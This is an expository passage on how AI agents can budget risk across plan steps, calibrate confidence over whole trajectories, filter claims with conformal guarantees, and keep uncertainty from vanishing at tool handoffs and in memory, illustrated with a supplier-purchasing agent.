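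The supplier agent can divide a 5% limit over its ten steps in the same way. An equal split allows each step a 0.5% chance of failure, so each needs a credence of at least 0.995. Suppose that halving the risk of any step doubles what the agent must spend on checking it. At a risk of 0.5%, eight routine steps cost $2 each to check, and two difficult ones, which need a lawyer or a site visit, cost $32 each. The agent can save money by accepting more risk on the difficult steps and less on the routine ones:

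| | Equal split | Unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of each routine step | 0.5% | 0.3125% |
| Risk of each difficult step | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Sum of the ten risks | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of each routine step | $2 | $3.20 |
| Cost of each difficult step | $32 | $12.80 |
| Total cost | $80 | $51.20 |

The unequal split keeps the same guarantee with 36% less effort. No other split takes less effort under these assumptions. If reducing step i's risk to δᵢ takes cᵢ/δᵢ units of effort, then a small increase in δᵢ saves cᵢ/δᵢ² units of effort per unit of added risk. If this saving differs between two steps, the agent can reduce the total effort by moving some risk to the step with the larger saving. The savings are equal when each δᵢ is proportional to the square root of cᵢ. The difficult steps take sixteen times as much effort as the easy ones to reach the same risk, so they get four times the risk.

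This calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If the deposit is one of the difficult steps, the company may not want the agent to take extra risk there just because checking is expensive. Ono and colleagues set separate limits for different kinds of failure. In their example, a small passenger aircraft may have up to a 1% chance of missing parts of its itinerary but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. A purchasing plan could similarly have one limit for late delivery and a much lower one for sending money to the wrong account.

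### When the limit is too cautious

If the ten steps are independent, both splits give the plan a true failure probability of about 4.9%, so the sum bound overstates the risk only slightly. The bound is exact if no two steps can fail together. Ono and colleagues think that most path-planning problems are close to this case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another.

The equal split is most wasteful when the steps all fail together. Suppose that every step uses the same login and fails only if the login fails. The agent must make the login 99.5% reliable, so the plan fails only 0.5% of the time, a tenth of what the company allowed. The agent may run unnecessary checks or reject a plan that was safe enough. It can avoid this by listing causes of failure instead of steps. It then counts the login once and divides the rest of the allowed risk among errors specific to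 each step. Software agents probably need this correction more often than vehicles do, because many of their steps rely on the same document, account or model.

A fixed split of the allowed risk can also be too cautious, because the best split changes as the plan proceeds. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) chooses a new split each time it plans and selects from several precomputed rules for correcting disturbances. A plan that includes such corrections can support stronger guarantees than one that assumes no corrections after the start.

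However, replanning can also lead an agent to take too much risk. Suppose the supplier agent restores the full 5% allowance after every successful step, because nothing has gone wrong so far, and uses all of it on the next step. Each step then has a 95% chance of success, and the whole plan's chance of success is back to 0.60.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, proved a similar result for vehicles that plan several steps ahead, carry out one and then plan again. Even if each short plan gets only its proportional share of the total risk limit, it can place that whole share on its first step, so a vehicle that plans five steps ahead can end up taking five times the intended risk. In their solution, the program subtracts the risk of each action from a budget and does not add it back if the action turns out well. The program must also keep enough of the budget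 for an emergency stop. They tested this in driving simulations and ran it on an autonomous truck. For the supplier agent, an emergency stop could mean saving the draft order and passing it to an employee, as long as it can still do so safely.

### Keeping probabilities inside the plan

A risk budget sets how sure the agent must be, and the agent can use belief-state planning to plan the checks that would make it surer. A belief state assigns a probability to each situation the agent might be in. After each action, the agent updates these probabilities to reflect how the action may have changed the situation, then uses Bayes' rule to update them on what it observes. If the agent's model of the world is right, the belief state contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best next action. However, finding the best plan exactly is intractable for all but small problems.

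Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez made the approach practical for robots in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* (2013). Their planner replaces an ordinary planner's conditions, such as "the cup is on the table", with conditions of the form "the robot believes, with at least this probability, that the cup is on the table". Looking at the table then becomes a useful action, because it can raise the probability enough for the robot to reach for the cup. The planner works backwards from the goal to find how sure the robot must be before it looks. To save computation, it assumes that the most likely observation will occur, and replans if something else happens.

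The supplier agent could use the same method for its deposit. Suppose it must be 99.5% sure of the account number before paying, and a telephone check confirms 95% of correct numbers and 5% of wrong ones. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the number is correct by 19. To reach 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1, after one call, the agent needs odds of about 10.5 to 1 before it, a probability of 0.913. An agent that starts at 0.95 can plan to make one call and then pay, while one that starts at 0.80 must plan two independent calls.

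Conditions like these set a threshold for each claim, so the designer still has to derive those thresholds from the limit for the whole plan. If the threshold is 0.95 for each of ten claims, the planner can approve a plan that succeeds only 60% of the time.

Some recent systems give a language model a belief state. In Chattopadhayay and Halder's *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program updates the probabilities and shows the model only the current ones, not the history of actions and observations. They tested it with GPT-4o on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 and indicates the right side 85% of the time. The agent should be at least 91% sure before opening a door, the same threshold as for the supplier agent's record updates. Listening once leaves it 85% sure, and opening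 a door then has an expected value of −6.5. Two matching reports make it 97% sure and raise the expected value to about +6.7.

Without the belief state, GPT-4o opened a door without listening first in all 40 trials and chose correctly in 32. The results were the same when it described its beliefs in words. With the belief state's calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 trials. The advantage is uncertain, because a separate run of 25 trials with the same settings had 21 successes. On a larger task, a simulated network with 64 possible states, the belief state made no clear difference to the agent's score.

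The method also needs someone to provide a correct model of the world, which is easy in the two-door example but hard in the supplier example. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes an agent that learns such a model from its observations, starting from a language model's prior knowledge. The agent represents its beliefs as a sample of possible situations and refines the model as it acts. Because it never sees the true situation, it performed best when its planner rewarded exploration. Another method, which learned from the true situations, performed best without that reward.

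### A guarantee for the whole sequence

A robot can get a guarantee for a whole sequence of steps without a model of the world or a trustworthy probability for each step, as Ren, Dixit and colleagues showed in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). At each step, a language model proposes several actions as a multiple-choice question and scores each one by its token probabilities. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If one option is left, the robot takes it, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

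The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. For each past task with several steps, Ren and colleagues record the lowest score the model gave to a correct option at any step. Suppose they have 99 past tasks and want a 90% guarantee. They sort the 99 lowest scores and set the cut-off at the tenth from the bottom. If the new task comes from the same source as the past ones, its lowest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off. In the other 90% of cases, the correct option meets the cut-off at every step.

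Because the guarantee applies to whole tasks, the researchers don't have to add up the steps' risks or assume that the steps are independent. If errors tend to occur together, the past tasks already reflect this. The robot also doesn't need to see the whole sequence in advance, since it applies the same cut-off to each step as it arrives.

The guarantee holds on average over tasks of the same kind, so it may fail for the supplier agent when the company starts buying from a new kind of supplier. It covers the choice of action but not its execution, and it assumes that the person who helps chooses correctly. If the language model's scores are uninformative, the guarantee still holds, but the robot will ask for help at almost every step.

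Later work tried to reduce unnecessary questions and extend the method. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac have the model retrieve earlier examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions before it scores the options. This leaves a smaller set of options with the same guarantee. *Explore until Confident* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches a building to answer a question. The robot stops once only one answer remains.

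### Estimating confidence over a whole trajectory

Many agents have neither a belief state nor a set of past tasks for calibration. The obvious way to estimate such an agent's chance of success is to multiply the confidence it reports at each step. This is correct if each number is the probability that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. In practice, the agent usually judges each step separately, and two kinds of error then make the estimate inaccurate.

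One problem with multiplying the steps' probabilities is that the steps may be dependent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that perfect calibration at every step doesn't imply calibration for the whole trajectory. As with combined claims, the joint probability of ten steps at 0.95 can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, but multiplying always gives 0.60. Agents' errors are especially likely to cluster because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. Lin and colleagues found that errors within a trajectory were linked in traces of up to 50 steps from four models.

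The other is overconfidence, which grows with every multiplication. If an agent reports 0.99 at each of ten independent steps but is right only 95% of the time, the reported product is 0.90, while the true probability that all ten succeed is 0.60. Clustered errors often make the product too low, whereas overconfidence makes it too high. The two effects can cancel, so a product that matches the success rate on one set of tasks may be badly wrong on another.

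The confidence that agents report may contain little information about the trajectory. Lin and colleagues found that it did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. They also found that agents could be overconfident late in a task even when their overall calibration looked good. For example, if an agent that reports 0.8 is right 90% of the time at early steps and 70% of the time at an equal number of late ones, its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its reported confidence. They therefore propose measuring calibration separately at several checkpoints. This matters for the supplier agent because the deposit comes late in its plan.

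In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared ways of predicting whether a whole trajectory had succeeded. They ran five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks that required several tool calls, including customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. They scored each method by how often it ranked a successful trajectory above a failed one (0.5 is chance).

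The performance of methods based on token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the values from each turn. The researchers mainly used the first turn, the last, the average or the lowest value, rather than a product over turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, the first action's probability was higher for failures than for successes and scored 0.23, while the average over all turns scored 0.73. For Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks, the average scored 0.30. A developer who picks one of these rules without testing it could trust the wrong trajectories.

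Among the methods that took little extra compute, asking the model to judge its finished trajectory worked best in most settings. The strongest method overall was often to run the task three more times and check how far the runs agreed. Two ways of measuring agreement usually ranked highest: comparing the types of action each run used, and having a separate model judge whether the runs reached the same outcome. No method was reliable for every model and task, and the margins of error were wide, typically about ±0.10.

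Repeated runs roughly quadruple the computation, and an agent that sends real deposits cannot repeat its task three times outside a simulation. Runs that rely on the same forged certificate will also agree with one another. A score that ranks trajectories well is not a probability, so the company has to check how often past trajectories with similar scores succeeded before it compares the score with a 5% risk limit.

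### When to reconsider a plan

An agent gains little from having a plan if it recalculates its chance of success after every step and compares the plan with every alternative. In Bratman's theory, someone who has adopted a plan needs "a special reason to give it up", in the words of a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. The agent's current plans filter out incompatible options before it spends time evaluating them, but a separate mechanism lets some through if they look important enough. The supplier agent would ignore a rival firm's offer of 1% off, but not a notice that its chosen supplier has gone bankrupt.

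This mechanism is difficult to set correctly. If it responds to too much, the agent wastes time reconsidering plans it will keep anyway, and if it responds to too little, the agent carries on with plans that no longer make sense. Bratman conjectured that designers might choose such an agent's habits of reconsideration entirely by their results, although he defended a more restricted approach for people.

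Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that reconsider their plans at different rates. They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid that *Introducing the Tileworld* presents as a test of how agents should reason in a changing environment. Holes appear and disappear on the grid, and the agent scores by reaching them in time. A bold agent finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on reconsideration that rarely changed their plans. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones. The best policy also depended on how long planning took, how much the agent could observe and how reliably its actions worked.

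A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose a check costs c, the world makes the plan useless with probability h at each step, and every step of a useless plan wastes w. An agent that checks every k steps pays c/k per step for checking. When the plan becomes useless, it wastes about k/2 steps before it notices, which costs hwk/2 per step on average. The total is lowest when

k = √(2c / hw)

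With c at 1, w at 2 and h at 1%, the agent should check every ten steps, so it can finish the ten-step order before it reconsiders. If the world changes four times as fast, it should check every five steps. A deposit makes one wrong step far worse than the others, so the agent should check just before it pays, even if it checked recently.

Language model agents must also choose which unobserved facts a plan may rely on. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan only as far as their observations allow with agents that assume the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. In a maze of nine rooms, some of the agents that made assumptions also received statistics, such as how often one room lay to the west of another. Both kinds of agent solved about the same share of the tasks. With the statistics, the agents that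 made assumptions needed about 40% fewer model calls, but more of their attempts failed. Without the statistics, they made only slightly fewer calls and still failed far more often.

The agents treated the statistics almost as facts, which is acceptance without any record of the original probability. All the statistics were accurate, so the experiment did not show how badly this can go. A mixed strategy, which started with assumptions and switched to observed facts after a certain number of failures, often reduced failed attempts with little increase in calls. Other agents replan in response to events. *PreFlect* (2026) describes one that makes a new plan when it stops making progress or when a condition the plan depends on no longer holds.

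When an agent notices a problem with its plan, it can repair the plan, make a new one or give up. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a threshold for this choice, based on how much of the plan the problem affects. Repair is best for small damage, because it takes less work and preserves most of the plan. For greater damage, the agent should make a new plan, or give up if even that isn't worth the effort. If each of ten steps depends on the one before and a random step fails, the agent must recheck 5.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the plan consists of five separate chains of two steps, the average is only 1.5. Making steps less dependent on one another therefore also makes the plan easier to keep.

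Tewari's model also includes a penalty for changing the plan, because other people may already rely on it. If the finance department has approved the order and the warehouse has cleared space, a slightly better supplier may not justify a new round of approvals. As language models reduce the work of planning, this penalty becomes the main reason to keep an old plan, and it would be the only reason if a new plan took no work to produce. Tewari checked these results numerically and found that they roughly match one benchmark of travel-planning agents, in which neither always repairing the plan nor always replanning was best throughout.

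## Reports, handoffs and memory

The supplier agent's report gives a purchasing manager twenty unhedged sentences, such as "The certificate expires on 30 June". If the manager knows that the agent is well calibrated and includes only claims with a credence of at least 0.9, they can infer that each sentence is at least 0.9 likely to be true and that the report contains at most two errors on average. They can't infer that the whole report is probably correct, since there may be no chance that twenty claims at 0.9 are all true. They also can't tell a claim at 0.91 from one at 0.999, because the report states both without qualification.

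Most readers don't know the threshold, and everyday usage may mislead them. If Hawthorne and his co-authors are right that asserting something requires near certainty, a reader will take each sentence as nearly certain and think it safe to rely on all twenty together. A company can avoid this by stating what it promises about errors in the whole report.

### Two promises about errors

The company could promise that a report probably contains no false claims, or only that a small share of its claims is false. Statisticians make the same distinction when they test many hypotheses at once. The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the average share of reported discoveries that are false. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes for candidates to study further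 can tolerate some false leads, so a low false discovery rate is enough. A regulator who will approve a drug if it succeeds on any one of ten measures needs a low familywise error rate, because one false success could put a useless drug on the market.

For the twenty-claim report, the two rates can be far apart:

| How the errors cluster | Chance that no claim is false | Average share of false claims | Chance that at most 10% of claims are false |
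|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is wrong | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| The claims are independent | 0.36 | 5% | 0.92 |
| Four documents with five claims each, every document all right or all wrong | 0.81 | 5% | 0.81 |
| One document, all right or all wrong | 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 |

The average share of false claims is 5% no matter how the errors cluster, so the company can promise an average of at most 10%. But it can promise a 90% chance of no errors only if all the claims come from one document. The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to limit the familywise error rate, uses the sum bound to divide the permitted risk among the claims.

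A report can be very bad even when the average share of false claims is low. If every claim comes from one document, there is a 5% chance that all of them are false. A company can make the stronger promise that a report will probably have at most 10% false claims. The last column gives the chance that a report meets this limit. That chance is below 90% for the four-document report because one bad document makes a quarter of its claims false.

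The guarantee a reader needs depends on how they will use the report. If they use its twenty claims to update twenty separate records, the payoff from each record doesn't depend on the others, so the average share of errors determines the expected result. A reader who places an order that depends on all twenty claims needs a high chance of no errors.

A promise of no errors also covers any lines the reader selects, but a promise about the share of errors doesn't. Suppose the agent is certain of eighteen lines, such as the supplier's country and legal form, but has a credence of only 0.5 in each of the other two, the account number and the expiry date. The average share of false claims is still 5%, yet a payment has an even chance of going to the wrong account. A developer could reduce the share by adding more easy lines, but that wouldn't make the account number more reliable.

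### Deleting claims until the rest are true

The best-known method for limiting the chance of any false claim comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It applies conformal prediction, the statistical method that Ren and colleagues used to decide when a robot should ask for help, to the claims in an answer. It has five steps:

1. The language model writes an answer and then splits it into short claims that people can check separately.
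2. A program scores each claim. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question five more times, and a claim scores higher the more of these answers support it.
3. People check every claim in a set of past answers. For each past answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims, which is just above the score of the highest-scoring false one.
4. The program sorts these cut-offs and chooses one that is high enough for the required proportion of answers. With 99 past answers and a 90% target, it takes the 90th from the bottom.
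5. When the model answers a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off, and the model joins the remaining claims into a text.

For the same reason as in the robot's case, this cut-off has a 90% chance of being high enough for a new question from the same source.

This is still a threshold rule, since the program compares each claim's score with a fixed level. But that level comes from a requirement on whole answers, so the method avoids the usual problem with conjunctions. The guarantee also holds when errors are clustered or the scores are poor, but poor scores make the program delete more. If the supplier agent gives each of twenty independent lines a score of 0.95, the program must break ties at random and can keep only about two lines on average.

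Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three sets, and checked the claims by hand. When GPT-4 wrote short biographies, only about 25% of its answers were free of false claims. Deleting around half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions people typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the proportion of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect. They also tried a weaker guarantee, under which a set fraction of each answer's claims must be true (70% for the biographies), but this spared few additional claims from deletion.

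### Reasoning, searches and images

A true claim can become useless if the program deletes another claim that it depends on. In one maths problem, the method deleted an equation but kept the next step, which began "Setting these equal gives". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that keeps such chains intact. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. At each possible cut-off, the program keeps a claim only if that claim and everything it depends on pass, and it uses the resulting sets of claims to calibrate the cut-off. With the chosen probability, every remaining step is true and follows from the question, known facts and the remaining steps before it, which is a stricter guarantee than Mohri and Hashimoto's.

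On competition maths problems, 90% of the filtered answers met this standard, and the program deleted only about a fifth of the claims. Intact chains were also easier for the model to build on when the researchers gave it back the filtered answers and told it to fill in the gaps. With the strictest filter, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the chains were intact, but only to 26% when the program had filtered each claim separately. However, GPT-4o struggled to draw the graphs for long arguments. For biographies, the graphs made no sense, because facts about a person's life seldom follow from one another. In a supplier report, some claims depend on others and some don't. The claim that the supplier holds a valid certificate depends on the claim that the certificate belongs to that supplier, but the supplier's telephone number doesn't depend on any other claim.

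*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also promises a high chance of no false step. To calibrate, it finds the smallest connected part of each past answer that contains a false step, since any larger part that includes it must fail too. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers whose combined claim scores pass a calibrated threshold, instead of deleting claims afterwards. These answers are more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depend heavily on one another.

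Aiming for error-free answers meant deleting many claims in multi-hop retrieval, where a system searches for documents several times and uses what it finds to write the next query. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two small models on three sets of 60 questions. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only claims that the evidence supported, as judged by the model itself. With a target of 95%, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the filter deleted 69% to 96% of the claims. With a target of 90%, it deleted 40% to 80%.

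Part of this loss probably comes from having so little calibration data. With only 30 past answers, a 95% target forces the program to use the strictest cut-off that any of them needed. One false claim with an unusually high score can then make the program delete most claims in every later answer.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) limits the average share of false claims in image descriptions. Its best method asks the model whether each of its own claims is true of the image, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. It then looks for the lowest cut-off at which the share of false claims is acceptable. Because it tries up to 20,000 cut-offs, some may look safe by chance, so the researchers apply a Bonferroni correction. This raises the guaranteed limit from the target of 10% to 17%, and the guarantee holds only with 90% probability over the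 choice of calibration images.

On everyday photographs, the five models tested did much better than the guarantee, averaging between 3.6% and 6.5% false claims. With three of the models, the program deleted every claim for 13% to 25% of the images, and with the other two it did so for none. With LLaVA-1.5, it removed 97% of the false claims, but 59% of the claims it removed were true. Invoices, which the supplier agent would often have to read, were harder. With the two models tested on them, the program deleted every claim for 40% and 53% of the images.

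Limiting the share of errors is mathematically harder than limiting the chance of any error, because deleting a claim can never add an error to a report but can raise the share of errors. If a report has one false line in twenty and the program deletes ten true ones, the share rises from 5% to 10%. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start at the strictest cut-off and lower it, stopping before the average share of false claims in the calibration data would exceed the limit. Their guarantee includes a small extra allowance that depends on how much replacing one calibration example can change the cut-off. On answers to medical questions, the method kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives they tested.

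| Method | What it promises | Result | What it deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | Probably no false claim | About 80% of answers | About half of the claims |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues, maths | Probably no false or unsupported step | 90% of answers | About a fifth of the claims |
| Rehman and Yeh, multi-hop retrieval | Probably no unsupported claim | 95.8–97.2% of answers at the 95% target | 69–96% of the claims |
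| Atabuzzaman and colleagues, everyday photographs | A small average share of false claims | 3.6–6.5% of claims false | Every claim for 0–25% of images |

### What the guarantee averages over

A 90% guarantee applies to the average across all reports, so a particular report may have a lower chance of being correct. Suppose 900 of the company's 1,000 suppliers are domestic and 100 are foreign. If the filter removes every error from the domestic reports but leaves at least one in each foreign report, 90% of the reports are correct and the company has kept its promise. The manager who buys from abroad still gets a false claim every time. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that results for one user or subject can differ greatly from the target. The company could calibrate separately for foreign suppliers, but it would need enough checked reports about them.

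The average also includes empty answers, which count as successes because they contain no false claims. In Rehman and Yeh's test of GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google searches, raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of answers with any content from 65% to 10%. The share of those answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%. A manager who saw a non-empty answer with a 95% guarantee would naturally trust it too much. On trivia questions, the same change raised the fully supported share of non-empty answers from 81% to 95%, but about half of all answers were empty at the higher target. A company should therefore report how often its non-empty answers are correct, as well as the overall rate.

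The choice of calibration data matters too. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into different calibration and test halves, the proportion of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A company that calibrates once and keeps the same cut-off could be consistently above or below its target. It must also recalibrate if it changes the model.

Prinster and colleagues consider an average guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a system, but less informative about a particular action. A company can use such a guarantee to decide whether to let the agent write reports, but it needs evidence about a specific account in a report to decide whether to pay that account.

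### General disclaimers and marks on single claims

Many AI products carry a general warning that their answers may contain errors. In the supplier report, this warning would have the same role as the preface in Makinson's book. It warns readers not to treat the whole report as settled, even when there are good grounds for each line. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one error is 0.64, so the warning is probably true.

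But a warning that appears on every report doesn't help the reader judge any particular one. It is the same whether the report has a 0.36 or a 0.95 chance of being fully correct, and it doesn't identify which lines to check. A manager who takes it seriously must either check everything or guess which lines might be wrong, and one who has seen it hundreds of times may ignore it.

Marking each claim with its credence is more useful when the credences differ. Suppose eighteen lines of a report have a credence of 0.99 and two have a credence of 0.59. The expected number of errors is one, the same as for twenty lines at 0.95, so the same general disclaimer would suit both reports. But separate marks show the manager which two lines to check. If both are right and the claims are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct rises from 0.29 to 0.83. When every line is marked 0.95, confirming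 two raises it only from 0.36 to 0.40.

Separate marks still don't show how the errors cluster. Twenty marks of 0.95 are compatible with any row of the first table. A report should also give the source of each claim, so the reader can see when several claims depend on the same document. It could also include a credence for any combination of claims the reader is likely to need, such as the account number and the address.

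How a language model responds to a warning depends on the warning's form. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models grant or refuse access to files based on a stored note that overstated a user's permissions. When the note was stated flatly, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests. When Kwon labeled the note as unverified, this fell to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 71% for Llama 3.1 70B. The label made no difference for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B.

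A stronger instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong decisions, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the note was correct.

Hedging the claim itself had a more consistent effect. When a note said that a user, Alice, was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted no unauthorized requests and the other three granted 24% to 40%, compared with 81% for the flat statement. But most of the models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. Each test used only one claim, so it compared a label with a hedge, not a disclaimer over many claims with separate marks on each. The results still suggest that designers should keep doubt inside the claim where possible. They also need to test the exact wording, because a model may treat a claim at 0.95 as worthless if the report calls it "probable".

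### How doubt disappears at a handoff

A payment program that reads only the account-number field receives neither kind of warning. Suppose the supplier agent finds different account numbers on two invoices and gives the first a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49. It has to enter one, so it enters the first. It would have made the same tool call if it had been 99% sure, so the payment program treats the number as settled in both cases.

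In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this confidence laundering. One component makes a fragile decision and passes it on in a form that looks sound. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a value in the correct database field looks checked. The next component uses the decision as a premise, and later steps can make the original choice look even more secure. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the interface between components, which can carry the decision but not the alternatives. Better estimates of confidence, whether at each step or over a whole trajectory, don't help if they never reach the component that has to act.

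The next component could estimate the risk again, for example by noticing that the account number has too few digits. But if both numbers have a valid format, nothing in the tool call shows that there was a second number. Asking a language model for a new confidence figure is also unreliable, since Kim and Kang found that a model's confidence in the same answer changes with the text before it.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of a model's original uncertainty different kinds of handoff preserve. They used Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, and questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. The model answered each question several times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning, treating many different meanings as a sign of high uncertainty. They then tried to recover this uncertainty from four kinds of message: the answer alone, the answer with a confidence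 score, the answer with a written description of the doubt, and a signal taken from the model's internal states.

The model's internal states gave the best signal of its uncertainty. Small classifiers could predict the uncertainty well from these states, and better from later layers than from earlier ones. The questions' difficulty ratings were a poor substitute, since the model's answers varied about as much on easy questions as on hard ones. In another comparison, across several models, passing on some signal of uncertainty made the next component less overconfident.

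These results support the claim that an answer alone loses information, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. The researchers measured uncertainty by how much the model's answers varied, so a model that repeated the same wrong answer would count as certain. Recovering that uncertainty also does not ensure better decisions. The main experiment tested one small model on one set of questions, and it covered answers rather than tool calls.

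The remedy, which Shi and colleagues call latent uncertainty, is to attach part of the model's internal state to the decision. In the simplest form, a classifier converts that state into a risk score. A richer form adds a few numerical vectors to the next model's input, and the richest passes some of the internal activations directly. The richer forms can preserve more information than a single score, which leaves out the reason for doubt. An agent with a credence of 0.51 should telephone the supplier if the doubt comes from two conflicting invoices, but ask for a clearer copy if it comes from a blurred scan.

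This approach needs access to a model's internal states, which most commercial models don't provide. The next component must also be able to use those states, which a payment program or a finance clerk can't do. Internal signals are hard for people to interpret, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the decision. They accept that a score or a written explanation is enough when the risk is simple.

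For most companies, the practical way to pass on doubt is to add a few fields to the tool call. The supplier agent could send the account number with its credence in that number, the rival number, the invoice each came from and the reason for the doubt. The payment program also needs a rule for using these fields, such as holding any payment for which a rival number exists, or it would send the money despite the doubt.

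### When memory turns a guess into a fact

An agent that works with the same supplier for months can't keep every conversation in its input, so it stores short notes and retrieves them later. Each note is a handoff from the agent to its later self, which may have no other record of what happened.

Kwon found that memory software can remove the doubt from a note before the agent reads it. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to condense conversations into separate facts. Given a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, both always rewrote it as a confident statement that she was an administrator. A simpler system that stored the original words never did this.

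This can happen without any attempt to deceive the agent. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost that status. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the note and the agent granted no unauthorized requests. If the change came up somewhere the agent never saw, the old statement remained, with nothing to show that it was out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, which was every request that exceeded her real permissions.

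Naming a source in the note did little to help. Most models gave the same weight to "a user states" as to a flat assertion, and a false reference to an official system also misled models. A second source helped far more. When the agent could look Alice up in a directory, the three models tested made no wrong decisions and referred nothing to a person. However, the directory was always right, and Kwon built these scenarios by hand, so the percentages depend on the chosen mix of requests. The supplier agent could similarly check a remembered account number against the company's payment records before sending money. Two notes from the same forged invoice would count as only one source.

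A stored guess can also prevent an agent from discovering that the guess was wrong. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets no response from an online service several times and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The service may only have been limiting the number of requests. Because of the note, the agent avoids the service in later sessions and never sees it working. Correcting the note to say that the service works doesn't solve the problem, since the next temporary error reverses the correction.

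Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a number for each. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the program updates its number p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)

where e is the strength of the new evidence, from 0 to 1. The program never lets the number go above 0.99. When the agent retrieves the memory, it sees all the possible conclusions with their numbers, so it still has a reason to try the service again. With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, BeliefMem had the best average results among the methods compared on two benchmarks, one with long conversations and one with simulated household tasks.

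The numbers in BeliefMem are not quite credences, because those for competing conclusions don't have to add up to 1. When new evidence supports one conclusion, the program lowers the number for a competing one to 0.25. The formula also treats each observation as independent evidence. If the supplier agent starts at 0.6 for an account number and counts each of three readings of the same invoice as new evidence with a strength of 0.5, the number rises to 0.8, 0.9 and then 0.95. The number would pass the agent's threshold even though the agent had learned nothing after the first reading.

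Other designs store confidence but don't always use it when writing the answer. *PreCoMem* (2026) describes a memory that labels each item as a fact or a hypothesis, gives it a confidence weight, and links it to the conversation it came from. The program uses the weights to decide which items to retrieve first, but doesn't show the weights to the model that writes the answer. Ranking helps when a well-supported item competes with a doubtful one. But if the only stored item about an account number is a guess, it will still come first, and the model won't see its low weight.

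*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that tracks uncertainty from storage through to the answer. It keeps the original material separate from anything derived from it, and facts tied to a source separate from inferences that may change. An inference therefore can't overwrite the evidence behind it, although the system may still misread that evidence. Each derived item has a source and a confidence. The system answers with citations and an overall confidence, or abstains if it can't support an answer.

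*Agent Zero Memory*'s approach takes more storage and more reading than a list of short facts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing an agent's evidence, describes this as a conflict between keeping memory compact and keeping the agent accountable. It recommends treating each stored item as a piece of evidence with an origin, a history of changes, conditions under which it remains valid, and a record of what the agent later used it for.

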